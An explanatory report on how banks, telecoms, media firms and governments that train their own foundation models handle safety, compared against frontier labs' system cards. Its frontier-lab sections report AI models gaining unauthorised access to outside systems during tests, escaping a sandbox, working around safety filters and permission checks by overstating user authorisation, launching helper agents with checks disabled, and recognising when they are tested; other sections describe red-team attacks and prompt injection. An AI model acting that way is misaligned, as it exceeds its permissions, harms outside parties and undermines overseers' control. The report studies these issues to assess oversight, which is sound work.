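# Safety practices of banks, media companies, telecoms and governments that train their own foundation models

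## Who trains their own models, and how their safety work can be judged

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data at large scale and then adapted to many tasks. The best-known foundation models come from frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose main business is building the most capable general models. Some banks, payment companies, telecoms and public research bodies, and at least one news company, also train foundation models from raw data. Here, "in-house developers" means organizations like these, whose main business or duty is something else. Their models screen payments, inform loan decisions and answer questions from the public, and anyone can download several of them.

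### Pretraining, fine-tuning and buying

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from raw data before developers adapt it for a particular use. A language model learns from text split into words and word fragments called tokens. It repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to reduce the errors. SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, pretrained a model named A.X K2. According to the company's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the model has 688 billion parameters, and pretraining covered about 8.2 trillion tokens under a plan for roughly 70 days of training on 512 Nvidia B200 chips.

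Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a much smaller, chosen set of data. Jupiter-N's developers fine-tuned Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super to add Welsh, which the original does not support. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) explains that pretraining a frontier model is out of reach for most nations, citing the 39.3 million chip-hours used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 models.

Buying means paying for access to a finished model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, gives the example of Australia, which signed a 12-month agreement with OpenAI.

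Whether an organisation buys, fine-tunes or pretrains a model determines which safety problems it can fix itself. A buyer depends on the vendor's safety work and can add little beyond filters and access rules. An organisation that fine-tunes can add its own safety training, but it often cannot see what data the original model was trained on. Lu and colleagues point out that most models people call open-source come with their parameters but without full details of their data. An organisation that pretrains controls the data from the start, but it has no earlier developer's safety work to rely on.

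### Who pretrains, and why

Payments is the busiest field. *PRAGMA* (2026), by Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, describes the models of Revolut, a digital bank based in London, and Visa researchers have described theirs in *TransactionGPT* (2025) and *TREASURE* (2025). NVIDIA, which sells the chips for such projects, names Mastercard, Stripe and Adyen as builders on its page *Why Financial Institutions Are Converging on Transaction Foundation Models*. Starling Bank announced in October 2026 that it would train a model on a British-run cloud, according to Faridi's *Starling Bank Partners With Nvidia To Build Banking Transactional Foundation Model* (2026), and the payment firm Antom followed in November with *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026). JPMorgan's researchers have so far set out a research agenda, in *Toward Structured Financial Foundation Models* (Raman, Mishra and colleagues, 2026).

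All of these concern payment, banking or other financial records. Far fewer banks pretrain a conversational model. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, has done so, and *GigaChat Family* (2025) describes its models. The cost of computing explains part of the difference. Revolut trained its largest model on 32 chips for about two weeks, or some 11,000 chip-hours, while SK Telecom's plan for A.X K2 comes to about 860,000 chip-hours on newer chips.

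Bloomberg is the clearest example in media. Among telecoms, SK Telecom and its rival KT pretrain their own models, as does SoftBank in Japan through a subsidiary, SB Intuitions. China Telecom reports in *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) that it pretrained a 285-billion-parameter model on 8,192 Chinese-made Ascend chips and is now training towards a trillion parameters. Public projects include Switzerland's Apertus and the Falcon models from a state-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates. Another public project, described in *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026), trained Japanese models from scratch on about 12 trillion tokens.

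Banks train their own models mainly because of their private data. Banks and other companies fear that knowledge they share with AI developers could help train future competitors, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026). A frontier lab also could not easily train these models for them, because it does not have their payment histories. Raman and colleagues note that even within a bank, staff cannot simply pool all the records, because the records are sensitive and have permissions attached.

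Telecoms and states train their own models partly because they want models that work well in their own languages. Kim Tae-yoon, who heads SK Telecom's foundation model office, told Computer Weekly in *South Korea debuts foundation model in sovereign AI push* that the company designed A.X K2's predecessor "from the ground up to learn in Korean". A.X K2 has a modest advantage in Korean. It narrowly beat the best Chinese and American open models on two of three Korean-language tests and lost to one of them on the third. In the first stage of its pretraining, English web text outweighed Korean by more than three to one.

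National control is probably the stronger reason for governments to train their own models. A foreign vendor can raise its prices, alter a model or suspend the service without warning. Lu and colleagues add that whoever owns a model shapes how it frames history and national identity. Some of them worked on public models, including Apertus, so they know the case for building one first-hand. A state that owns its model avoids a foreign company's political choices, but it can also decide how the model treats criticism of the state.

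Seven cases get close attention in the sections that follow:

- Bloomberg, the financial news and data company, with a financial language model that it keeps inside the company.
- Revolut, with models trained on customers' banking records, alongside comparable work at the payment companies.
- Sberbank, with a general-purpose chatbot model.
- SK Telecom, which released A.X K2 to everyone.
- KT, a telecom with its own safety department and published tests.
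- China Telecom, a state-owned operator under compulsory pre-release testing.
- The Swiss public institutions behind Apertus, a model built around data compliance.

Some of these are borderline cases. SK Telecom and KT now present themselves as AI companies, and the unit that builds China Telecom's models is called the Xingchen AGI Lab. All three belong here because they still make their money mainly from running networks. SB Intuitions works only on AI but is part of a telecom group. It also works with NICT, a Japanese public research institute. Under an agreement that NICT (2026) announced in February, SB Intuitions trains the models and NICT contributes language data and methods for detecting and suppressing inappropriate outputs.

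Universities raise the opposite difficulty, since AI research is part of their job. Lu and colleagues count a state-backed research body as government when it carries out a national aim, and by that definition Apertus is a government model. However, they count more than pretraining as "building" a model. They include Singapore's SEA-LION, and several SEA-LION versions are Meta or Google models that were trained further.

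### Models that converse and models that score

Users can ask a language model for anything because it reads and writes text, whereas a transaction model reads payment or banking records and outputs scores or numerical summaries of customers. Revolut's model, a typical example, is pretrained to fill in hidden parts of a customer's history. It can then turn any history into a list of numbers, which a small add-on converts into, say, the probability that the customer will default on a loan. Ostroukhov and colleagues chose a design for such predictions "rather than open-ended generation". Visa's TransactionGPT can also generate plausible future payments, but users don't converse with it.

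The typical danger with a language model is a user with bad intentions. Koki Wataoka, who leads the safety team at SB Intuitions, presented an example from the company's own tests in a set of slides (Wataoka, 2025). The tester posed as a well-known actor who had lost her phone and could no longer find her daughter's nursery. The message was full of typing errors, which is one of the attack styles on the team's list. The model replied with sympathy and gave a nursery's name, street address and telephone number. The team then used a corrected answer for training, which declines to give information that could identify a person or their family.

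A transaction model can cause harm without anyone attacking it. *CADENCE* (Wu and Huang, 2026) describes credit decisions at Slope, an American firm that assesses small businesses from their bank accounts. Estimates of recurring income and costs make up more than half of the weight in its model for predicting default, so "small errors in recurrence travel directly into approvals, limits, and losses". About a third of incoming money arrives as generic transfers, which could be client fees or loans. Slope's older method sometimes underestimated revenue or missed new income. A healthy business whose clients pay by transfer can therefore look poorer than it is and get a smaller credit line, or none. The owner did not prompt the model and may not know that one was involved. Slope's new model is far too small to count as a foundation model, but a large model could misread an account and lead to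 a refused loan in the same way.

The usual measures of language-model safety therefore apply poorly to a model that scores customers. Two such measures are the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that draw a harmful answer, and over-refusal, declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A scoring model has no requests to refuse. For the customer, the important questions are how often the score is wrong, whether it is wrong more often for some groups, and whether anyone can explain and correct it.

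### Where safety work happens

Safety work starts with the training data. Developers of language models filter out text they do not want the model to learn and mask personal details. SK Telecom, for instance, replaces email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders so the rest of the text stays usable. Developers of transaction models take an equivalent step when they choose which facts about a customer to include, because privacy and financial rules limit which of them may inform certain decisions.

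Safety training comes after pretraining and teaches a language model to decline or safely answer harmful requests. Developers first show the model examples of good answers, and many then let it produce its own answers and reward the better ones. For A.X K2, about 79,000 of the nine million examples in the first step, just under one per cent, concern safety. In the second step, another language model rates each answer for harm. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* stresses that safe answers earn the reward, a sensible precaution against the model learning merely to refuse. Wataoka warns that safety data often makes a model worse overall, and colleagues at SB Intuitions built a Japanese test of which requests a model should answer and which it should refuse.

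Red-teaming means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. SB Intuitions has described its red-teaming in unusually concrete terms. The team listed more than 500 kinds of risk and more than 30 styles of attack, and over twenty people attack the models daily, working through the combinations. The team uses successful attacks to measure how safe the current model is and, with corrected answers added, to train the next one. Much of this work depends on judgement. When a tester asked whether it was safe for the model to tell someone with suspected hay fever to see a doctor, Wataoka ruled that it was, citing the company's written rules for model behaviour, but conceded on the same slide that nobody could decide whether the ruling was correct. The company has since listed 396 risks for medical situations alone.

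Ordinary red-teaming looks for bad answers, while a dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could materially help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or act harmfully on its own. These evaluations matter more as models become more capable.

A release review is the process for deciding whether to release a model, including its criteria and the person or body responsible. In a bank, it overlaps with model risk management, the rules banks follow to list, test, independently check and monitor the models they rely on. The decision matters most when the developer publishes the model's parameters, known as open weights, because anyone can then run or alter the model and the developer cannot recall it.

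After release, developers can log use, watch for misuse and place filters around the model. SB Intuitions built a separate model, Sarashina Guard, to detect risky content. If the weights are open, these defences protect only the developer's own service, because copies run by others don't include them. For transaction models, the concern is drift. Raman and colleagues point out that when a lender changes its policy, customers adapt, and patterns from the old records may no longer hold.

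### What a public document can prove

Outsiders know about this work almost entirely from technical papers and model cards, the public documents that describe a model's training, uses, tests and limits. The comparison below sorts each practice into one of three classes.

"Reported with results" means the developer describes the practice and publishes an outcome. For example, Wataoka charts the safety scores of SB Intuitions' models over time beside those of two OpenAI models and marks when red-teaming data came in. Developers often describe a practice without giving an outcome; the practice then counts as reported and its results as not mentioned.

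The label "stated as not done" applies only when the developer itself says it has not done something. SK Telecom masks personal details in the text it collects itself but writes that it does not re-process public datasets, since their publishers already handle such details. SB Intuitions warns in the model card for *Sarashina2.2-3B* that it has not yet tuned the model to follow instructions and that the output may be objectionable. Such admissions are useful to anyone who builds on the model, and a developer should not be rated lower for making them than a competitor that says nothing.

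"Not mentioned" covers everything else, and it does not mean that nothing happened. Companies have ordinary reasons for silence. Revolut, for example, publishes only relative improvements in performance because it regards the absolute figures as commercially sensitive. A model card can also leave out much of a company's safety work. The card for SB Intuitions' *Sarashina2.2-Vision-3B*, a model that reads images as well as text, has one line on safety in its limitations section, which says that the model "has limited safety training". It does not mention that the company has twenty people attacking its models every day. The slides describing that work may not concern this model, and the card may be accurate about it. But developers who download the model will read the card, and undisclosed tests can't help them decide whether to put the model in front of customers.

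## What frontier labs do before and after releasing a model

Frontier labs publish long model cards, which they call system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a language model released on September 22, 2026, is a useful standard of comparison. It covers refusals, misuse, dangerous capabilities and the model's own conduct, and several of its results are unflattering to Anthropic.

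Anthropic also has two models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, with identical parameters but different restrictions. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks some work in biology and cybersecurity, while Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos only to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 of both models came out three weeks before Opus 5.5. It is more than 200 pages long and explains several of the company's standing procedures.

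### Safety training and refusal tests

Anthropic describes its safety training only briefly. The company filters its data, pretrains the model and then trains it further to follow Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants the model to have. Workers hired through data platforms choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. In the training section of the Fable and Mythos card, Anthropic does not say how many training examples concerned safety, whereas SK Telecom gives that figure for A.X K2.

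In *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic explains that a safety evaluation measures whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. The results help developers decide whether a model is ready for release, which safeguards it needs and what the next round of training should address. Anthropic also concedes that "safer than its predecessor" only means that a model scored better on a set of tests someone built.

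Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 on both single messages and longer conversations. The model responded harmlessly to harmful single-message requests slightly less often than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, and the decline was mainly in requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations it did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. It rarely refused harmless requests.

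Anthropic also tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks through software tools. Of the models compared, it helped most often with legitimate security work, including work an attacker could also use, and refused malicious requests least often. The two results probably have a common cause, since a model that helps security researchers with ambiguous requests will also help some attackers. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it adds to its products, so the version ordinary users get should be more cautious.

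Agents also face prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test that Anthropic reported, but Anthropic also found that Opus 5.5 was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. A bank or telecom that lets a model read customers' messages and act on them would need the same kind of test.

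### How a framework ties a capability to a safeguard

Dangerous-capability evaluations measure what a model could do for a determined attacker, so testers often use a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards and rarely refuses. A written safety framework then determines how the lab responds to the result. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy and has a separate one for complying with the laws that now regulate frontier models.

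A frontier lab first describes a route to catastrophe, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. It then sets a threshold, the level of ability at which that route becomes realistic. Staff and outside experts test the model and judge whether it has reached the threshold. If it has, the lab must have suitable protections in place when it releases the model.

Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

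- CB-1, the lower one, applies to a model that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon.
- CB-2, the higher one, applies to a model that could in practice replace rare experts, whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, so it released the model with the same expanded biological safeguards it uses for Fable. The company found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had led it to judge Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2. Anthropic had described that earlier judgement as somewhat uncertain.

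The card for Mythos 5.2, released in November and quoted at length in the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes a test in which participants had 16 hours to work on a scientific problem with the model's help. One scenario concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and the other rare earths. Graders scored the participants' reports and estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare earths scenario said that they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2.

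Those figures suggest that the model is a powerful research assistant, but no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited literature that was only superficially relevant. It concluded that the model is good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which technical details matter. Based on that evidence, the company decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

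Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but objects to the method. He says Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement, and readers cannot tell what result would have changed it. The objection is fair because, without a number fixed in advance, each new model can look like a small step from the last one, and a company under commercial pressure can keep concluding that the threshold is slightly higher.

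An influence-operations test of Mythos 5.1 shows how much room labs have for judgement when interpreting results. The test measures how well a model can plan and run a covert campaign against simulated people. The helpful-only version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic nevertheless called the result inconclusive, for two sensible reasons: the test had become so easy that it no longer distinguished strong models from one another, and it involved no real people.

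OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works in a similar way. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, OpenAI announced that the model was its first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with stronger protections against harmful use. Before the launch, the company had said it would at first limit the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers. Under both companies' frameworks, crossing a threshold changes the conditions of release but does not necessarily prevent it.

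Safeguards can block harmless requests from ordinary users. Anthropic set its cybersecurity filters for Opus 5.5 to leave a wider margin against jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's restrictions. The company is still trying to reduce how often the filters block harmless requests.

A developer that publishes open weights cannot rely on such filters, so its capability tests have to settle the question before release.

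### Testing the model's own conduct

Alignment tests examine whether a model does what its developers and users intend when nobody is trying to misuse it. Anthropic mainly uses an automated behavioural audit, which scores how the model behaves in simulated situations. According to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026), the audit of Opus 5.5 covered roughly 2,000 scenarios. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the model scored better than any other it had tested. The company had also added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents.

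Despite the better scores, Anthropic rates the overall risk higher than it did in the summer. In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 cited the company's finding that Fable 5 posed a "very low" alignment risk and reported no new concerns about Opus 5. By September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

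One of these incidents happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice at the time, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

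*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases, found in Anthropic's own records, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests built by an evaluation partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. It missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which staff found in August while preparing material for an outside evaluator. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found nothing else as severe.

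Someone discovered these incidents by going back to read saved transcripts. The fourth case dated from January, so Anthropic took about seven months to find it. An organisation that keeps no transcripts would probably never have found it.

### Outside testers and the release decision

Anthropic runs most of its evaluations itself. For Opus 5.5, it also named two outside evaluators, Frontier Design and METR, a research organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. METR had access to the model for ten business days, tested its capabilities on five tasks and received no payment (METR, 2026). METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit, and approved the final text.

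METR examined only whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's own research. It did not assess the model's alignment or check whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds. A claim that a model was "tested by outside evaluators" can therefore mean much less than a reader would assume, including when a bank or telecom makes it.

Outside testing still finds problems that developers would want to know about. During one partner's tests, Mythos 5.1 exploited a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment where testers run a model, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity and disclosed it publicly.

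The terms have since improved. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team. The company also provided equipment and office space and cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

Labs use the results of internal and external testing to help decide whether to release a model. Their safety frameworks set out who makes that decision. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided. Anthropic has since changed some of its governance, according to its August *Risk Report* (2026). Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leadership. In both companies,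 the people who decide are also responsible for commercial success. Naming them is still worthwhile, because outsiders then know who was responsible if a release goes wrong.

The *Risk Report* also describes a review held before Anthropic's own staff start using a model. This review matters because a model can do damage inside the company before its public release. A bank that builds a model only for its employees has the same reason to review it before they use it.

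### Monitoring after release

Anthropic monitors how its models behave in internal use. It found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases the model started helper agents with permission checks switched off. Such behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. A widely used agent produces so many completions that even a tiny share can add up to many cases.

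A system card can also change after release. OpenAI (2026) keeps a dated list of changes to the GPT-6 Astra card, so people who rely on the model can see what has changed since launch. On September 22 it noted that it had updated some alignment tests and added the model's new results. A week later it added an appendix on a new product, a set of always-on agents that run on the same model.

People harmed by a model get less guidance on how to report it. In the introduction to the Fable and Mythos card, Anthropic directs anyone who wants to contact the company to its general support page. It notified everyone affected by the four cybersecurity incidents, but it had found that harm itself. Someone harmed by Claude who has never used it might not know whom to tell.

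### Where the standard falls short

In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that misalignment risk is low. It says that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. If such misalignment exists anyway, Anthropic expects monitoring and other barriers to limit the damage.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples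 missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

The review was fairly light. It relied only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have blocked or redacted it but did neither. The conclusion is still troubling, because limited capability is the one protection that disappears as models improve.

A dispute about how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic shows how much outside evaluators' access to data matters. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show AI producing a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and that outside testing was consistent with this. METR later received extensive private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary, it estimated a speed-up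 of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models.

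Readers cannot check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. That worry is legitimate, but it means the public has to trust both organisations on a conclusion about catastrophic risk.

Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. A model that does so may behave better than it would in real use, which would make good scores misleading. In the *Risk Report*, Anthropic lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's card for its November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, recorded more signs of such awareness than before.

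AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders can hardly tell whether a company's training has improved a model's conduct or only taught it to do well on alignment tests. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. If so, even a perfect audit score would not show whether a model would try to escape.

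Frontier labs also differ from one another. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside their own companies, which METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). xAI did not take part, and its model cards have been much shorter than theirs. It published the Grok 4 card in August 2025, about six weeks after releasing the model, and the card was only a few pages long. A bank or telecom with a short model card may therefore be no less open than some frontier labs.

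### Seven practices to look for

In-house developers do not need to run every test in a 200-page card. Most of their models are far less capable than Opus 5.5, so a modest test showing that a model cannot help with weapons may be enough. Publishing a model's weights is a reason for more testing. For transaction models, checks for errors and unfair treatment largely replace refusal training and attack prompts.

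With those allowances, the same seven practices apply to each developer:

- Safety training: the developer carries it out and explains how.
- Red-teaming with published results: the developer publishes how often the attacks succeed.
- Dangerous-capability evaluation: the developer tests for the most serious dangers within the model's reach.
- Outside testing: someone independent of the developer tests the model, and the developer discloses what access and editorial freedom the tester had.
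- Written release criteria: the developer states in advance what would delay, restrict or prevent release, and who decides.
- Monitoring after release: the developer watches for misuse, errors and changes in behaviour, and acts on what it finds.
- A channel for reporting harm: anyone affected by the model, including people who never used it, can report a problem to someone with a duty to respond.

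## Bloomberg: a financial language model kept inside the company

Bloomberg sells data, news and analysis to finance professionals through its subscription service, the Terminal. In March 2023 it announced BloombergGPT, a language model it had pretrained for finance. Wu, İrsoy and colleagues noted in *BloombergGPT* (2023) that nobody had yet reported a large language model specialised in finance.

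The model has 50 billion parameters. Bloomberg assembled about 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text to train it. The financial text, called FinPile, runs from 2007 to 2022 and includes company filings, press releases and news. Most of it, 298 billion tokens, comes from websites that Bloomberg picked for their financial content, and only 5 billion tokens are Bloomberg's own journalism and analysis. Training took about 53 days on 512 Nvidia chips and used roughly 2.4 × 10²³ arithmetic operations.

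BloombergGPT beat three open models on most of the financial tests, but it was far from reliable. On a test of calculations based on companies' earnings reports, it gave exactly the right answer 43 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the next-best model. On a general exam covering 57 subjects, it scored 39 per cent, below the 44 per cent reported for OpenAI's GPT-3, a model from 2020.

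### Review, toxicity and safety training

In two paragraphs on ethical use, Wu and colleagues describe a "rigorous risk and testing assessment process" for Bloomberg's language products. It begins with careful guidelines for the people who label data. Before a launch, the central risk and compliance departments and the people responsible for the product, such as the newsroom, review it at several levels. Bloomberg also monitors the product after launch.

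A strength of this process is that people outside the AI team examine a product before clients do. But Wu and colleagues do not say what would stop a launch or who makes the final decision, and they give no example of a product that the review changed. The review and monitoring therefore count as reported, and their results as not mentioned.

Wu and colleagues write that Bloomberg takes "extraordinary care" with everything it publishes, but they provide no measurements of toxicity or bias. They argue that the harm depends on the application, so measuring it for the model as a whole "remains an open question". They have a point, because an offensive phrase does more damage in a headline than in a tool that picks out company names. Still, they cite earlier studies that measured bias and toxicity in general models of many sizes. Even a rough figure would have helped Bloomberg's product teams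 decide where to use the model.

The authors hoped that FinPile's cleaner text would make the model less likely to produce inappropriate content, but said they had not yet tested this. FinPile is also only half of the training data. The other half comes largely from public web collections, which they acknowledge still contain toxic language.

"BloombergGPT: A Large Language Model for Finance" describes a model that had only been pretrained. It lists alignment for finance as future work, in effect stating that no safety training had been done as of March 2023. Its chapters on evaluation and ethics do not mention red-teaming, dangerous-capability evaluations or outside testing. Omitting dangerous-capability evaluations matters little, because a model that knew less than GPT-3 was unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. Not mentioning red-teaming is a more serious gap, since Bloomberg was planning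 products based on the technology.

### What withholding the weights prevents

Bloomberg kept the weights private mainly because it feared its data could leak. Someone who has a language model's weights can extract long passages of the text it learned from, and FinPile contains private material that Bloomberg sells. Wu and colleagues also worried that a model trained on so many press releases, articles and filings could help someone write convincing fakes. They considered giving selected researchers access but concluded that the model might still leak.

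Withholding the weights works well against both dangers and lets Bloomberg correct or withdraw the model. The protection would be weaker if clients could query the model through a product, because some might get it to output its training text. Bloomberg could at least log such attempts and suspend the accounts involved.

Keeping BloombergGPT's weights inside the company does not protect clients from wrong answers. Wu and colleagues show the model turning plain English requests into the Terminal's query language. If it picked the wrong company, an analyst would receive real figures for that company, which are harder to spot as a mistake than nonsense. They also tested the model on judging whether news about a country was good or bad for its economy. A consistent bias against certain countries would affect every client who relied on those judgments.

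Secrecy can make such faults harder to find. The authors concede that outsiders cannot fully evaluate a model they have no access to, so the company has to rely more on its own tests. Anthropic and OpenAI also keep the weights of their leading models private, but they still test for misuse and publish results. Bloomberg promised to apply its existing testing and compliance controls to any product built on the model, and did not claim that secrecy was enough.

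### The models behind Bloomberg's products

Errors in Bloomberg's AI-generated news summaries reached readers even though Bloomberg completely controls the system that produces them. The company began adding the summaries to its articles in January 2025 and said that its subject experts evaluated them to keep improving the model. By late March, The Washington Times (2025) had found at least 20 stories whose summaries Bloomberg had removed after publication. The New York Times counted at least three dozen corrected summaries, including one on Bloomberg's breaking story about US car tariffs, according to an excerpt in *NY Times* (Price, 2025). These counts show that expert evaluation did not catch every mistake before publication, but calculating an error rate would require the total number of summaries.

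BloombergGPT was probably not the cause. In April 2026 Wayne Barlow, Bloomberg's global head of Terminal products, called it "a research model" that is "not used at all in any of our products", according to A-Team Insight's *Inside Bloomberg’s ASKB Roadmap*. Barlow said the products combine commercial models, open-weight models and smaller language models that Bloomberg builds itself. Bloomberg depends on the vendor's safety training for the commercial models, as any buyer does.

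The main product is ASKB, a conversational assistant for the Terminal that Bloomberg launched as a beta in February 2026 (Markets Media, *Bloomberg Introduces Agentic AI to the Terminal*, 2026). Barlow described several safeguards to A-Team Insight. Software can check whether a number in a summary appears in the cited source. Staff sort customer feedback by type to spot any increase in factual errors. Bloomberg also checks each new model against an internal accuracy target. For now, ASKB gathers and summarises information and leaves decisions to the user.

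The number check should catch an invented figure, but it could miss a real figure attached to the wrong year or company. Outsiders cannot tell how often that happens, because Bloomberg publishes neither the accuracy target nor ASKB's results. A-Team Insight notes that Bloomberg does publish the past accuracy of some of the datasets ASKB uses.

### When a model answers from documents

ASKB bases its answers on source documents. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches a collection for relevant passages and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. Companies use RAG to reduce invented answers, and one might also expect a model that reads only trustworthy documents to be safer.

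An, Zhang and Dredze tested that expectation at Bloomberg in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025). They put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Llama and Mistral, but not BloombergGPT. Each model answered with and without five paragraphs retrieved from English Wikipedia, and another model, Llama Guard 2, classified the answers as safe or unsafe.

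Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers when they were given documents. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3 per cent to 9.2 per cent, and the number of risk categories in which it was vulnerable rose from 7 to all 16. Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed best. Google's Gemma-7B also appeared safe, but this was because it was poor at using documents and refused 22 per cent of harmless questions whose answers were in them.

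Harmful documents explain only a small part of the increase. About 95 per cent of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer, yet Llama-3-8B still responded unsafely to 7.9 per cent of questions with those sets. In one case, a model turned a document about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. Models also added harmful details from their own training even when told to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training teaches a model to refuse direct questions but does not carry over to summarising sources, though they did not test this.

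They also found that prompts optimised to break Llama-3-8B on its own mostly failed once the model had documents to read. Attacks designed for the document setting worked better, but changing the prompt also changed which documents the search returned. A company that red-teams only the bare model could therefore miss weaknesses in its product and spend time on attacks that would not work there.

Later work supports part of this. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tested five open models on 346 harmful questions. They chose the documents themselves so that search quality could not affect the results. Every model gave the most unsafe answers when a document contained the harmful information. When the documents were on the same topic but lacked the answer, Qwen became less safe and Phi slightly so, while Gemma, Llama and Ministral stayed near their usual level or improved.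 All five became safer when given random documents.

Harmless documents can weaken a model's safety, but the effect varies so much between models that a company can't assume it will or won't occur. Bloomberg uses several models in ASKB, so it would need to test each combination. It has not disclosed whether it has repeated the experiment on ASKB.

### A list of risks for finance

An and colleagues used general definitions of harm, covering things such as malware and adult content. Those definitions would miss many of the worst answers in finance. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 risk categories for investment firms, brokers and their technology suppliers, including revealing confidential information, helping with market manipulation, and recommending a particular investment or broker. Such recommendations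 are a risk because firms that give financial advice have legal duties to their clients, and a chatbot could put a firm in breach of them.

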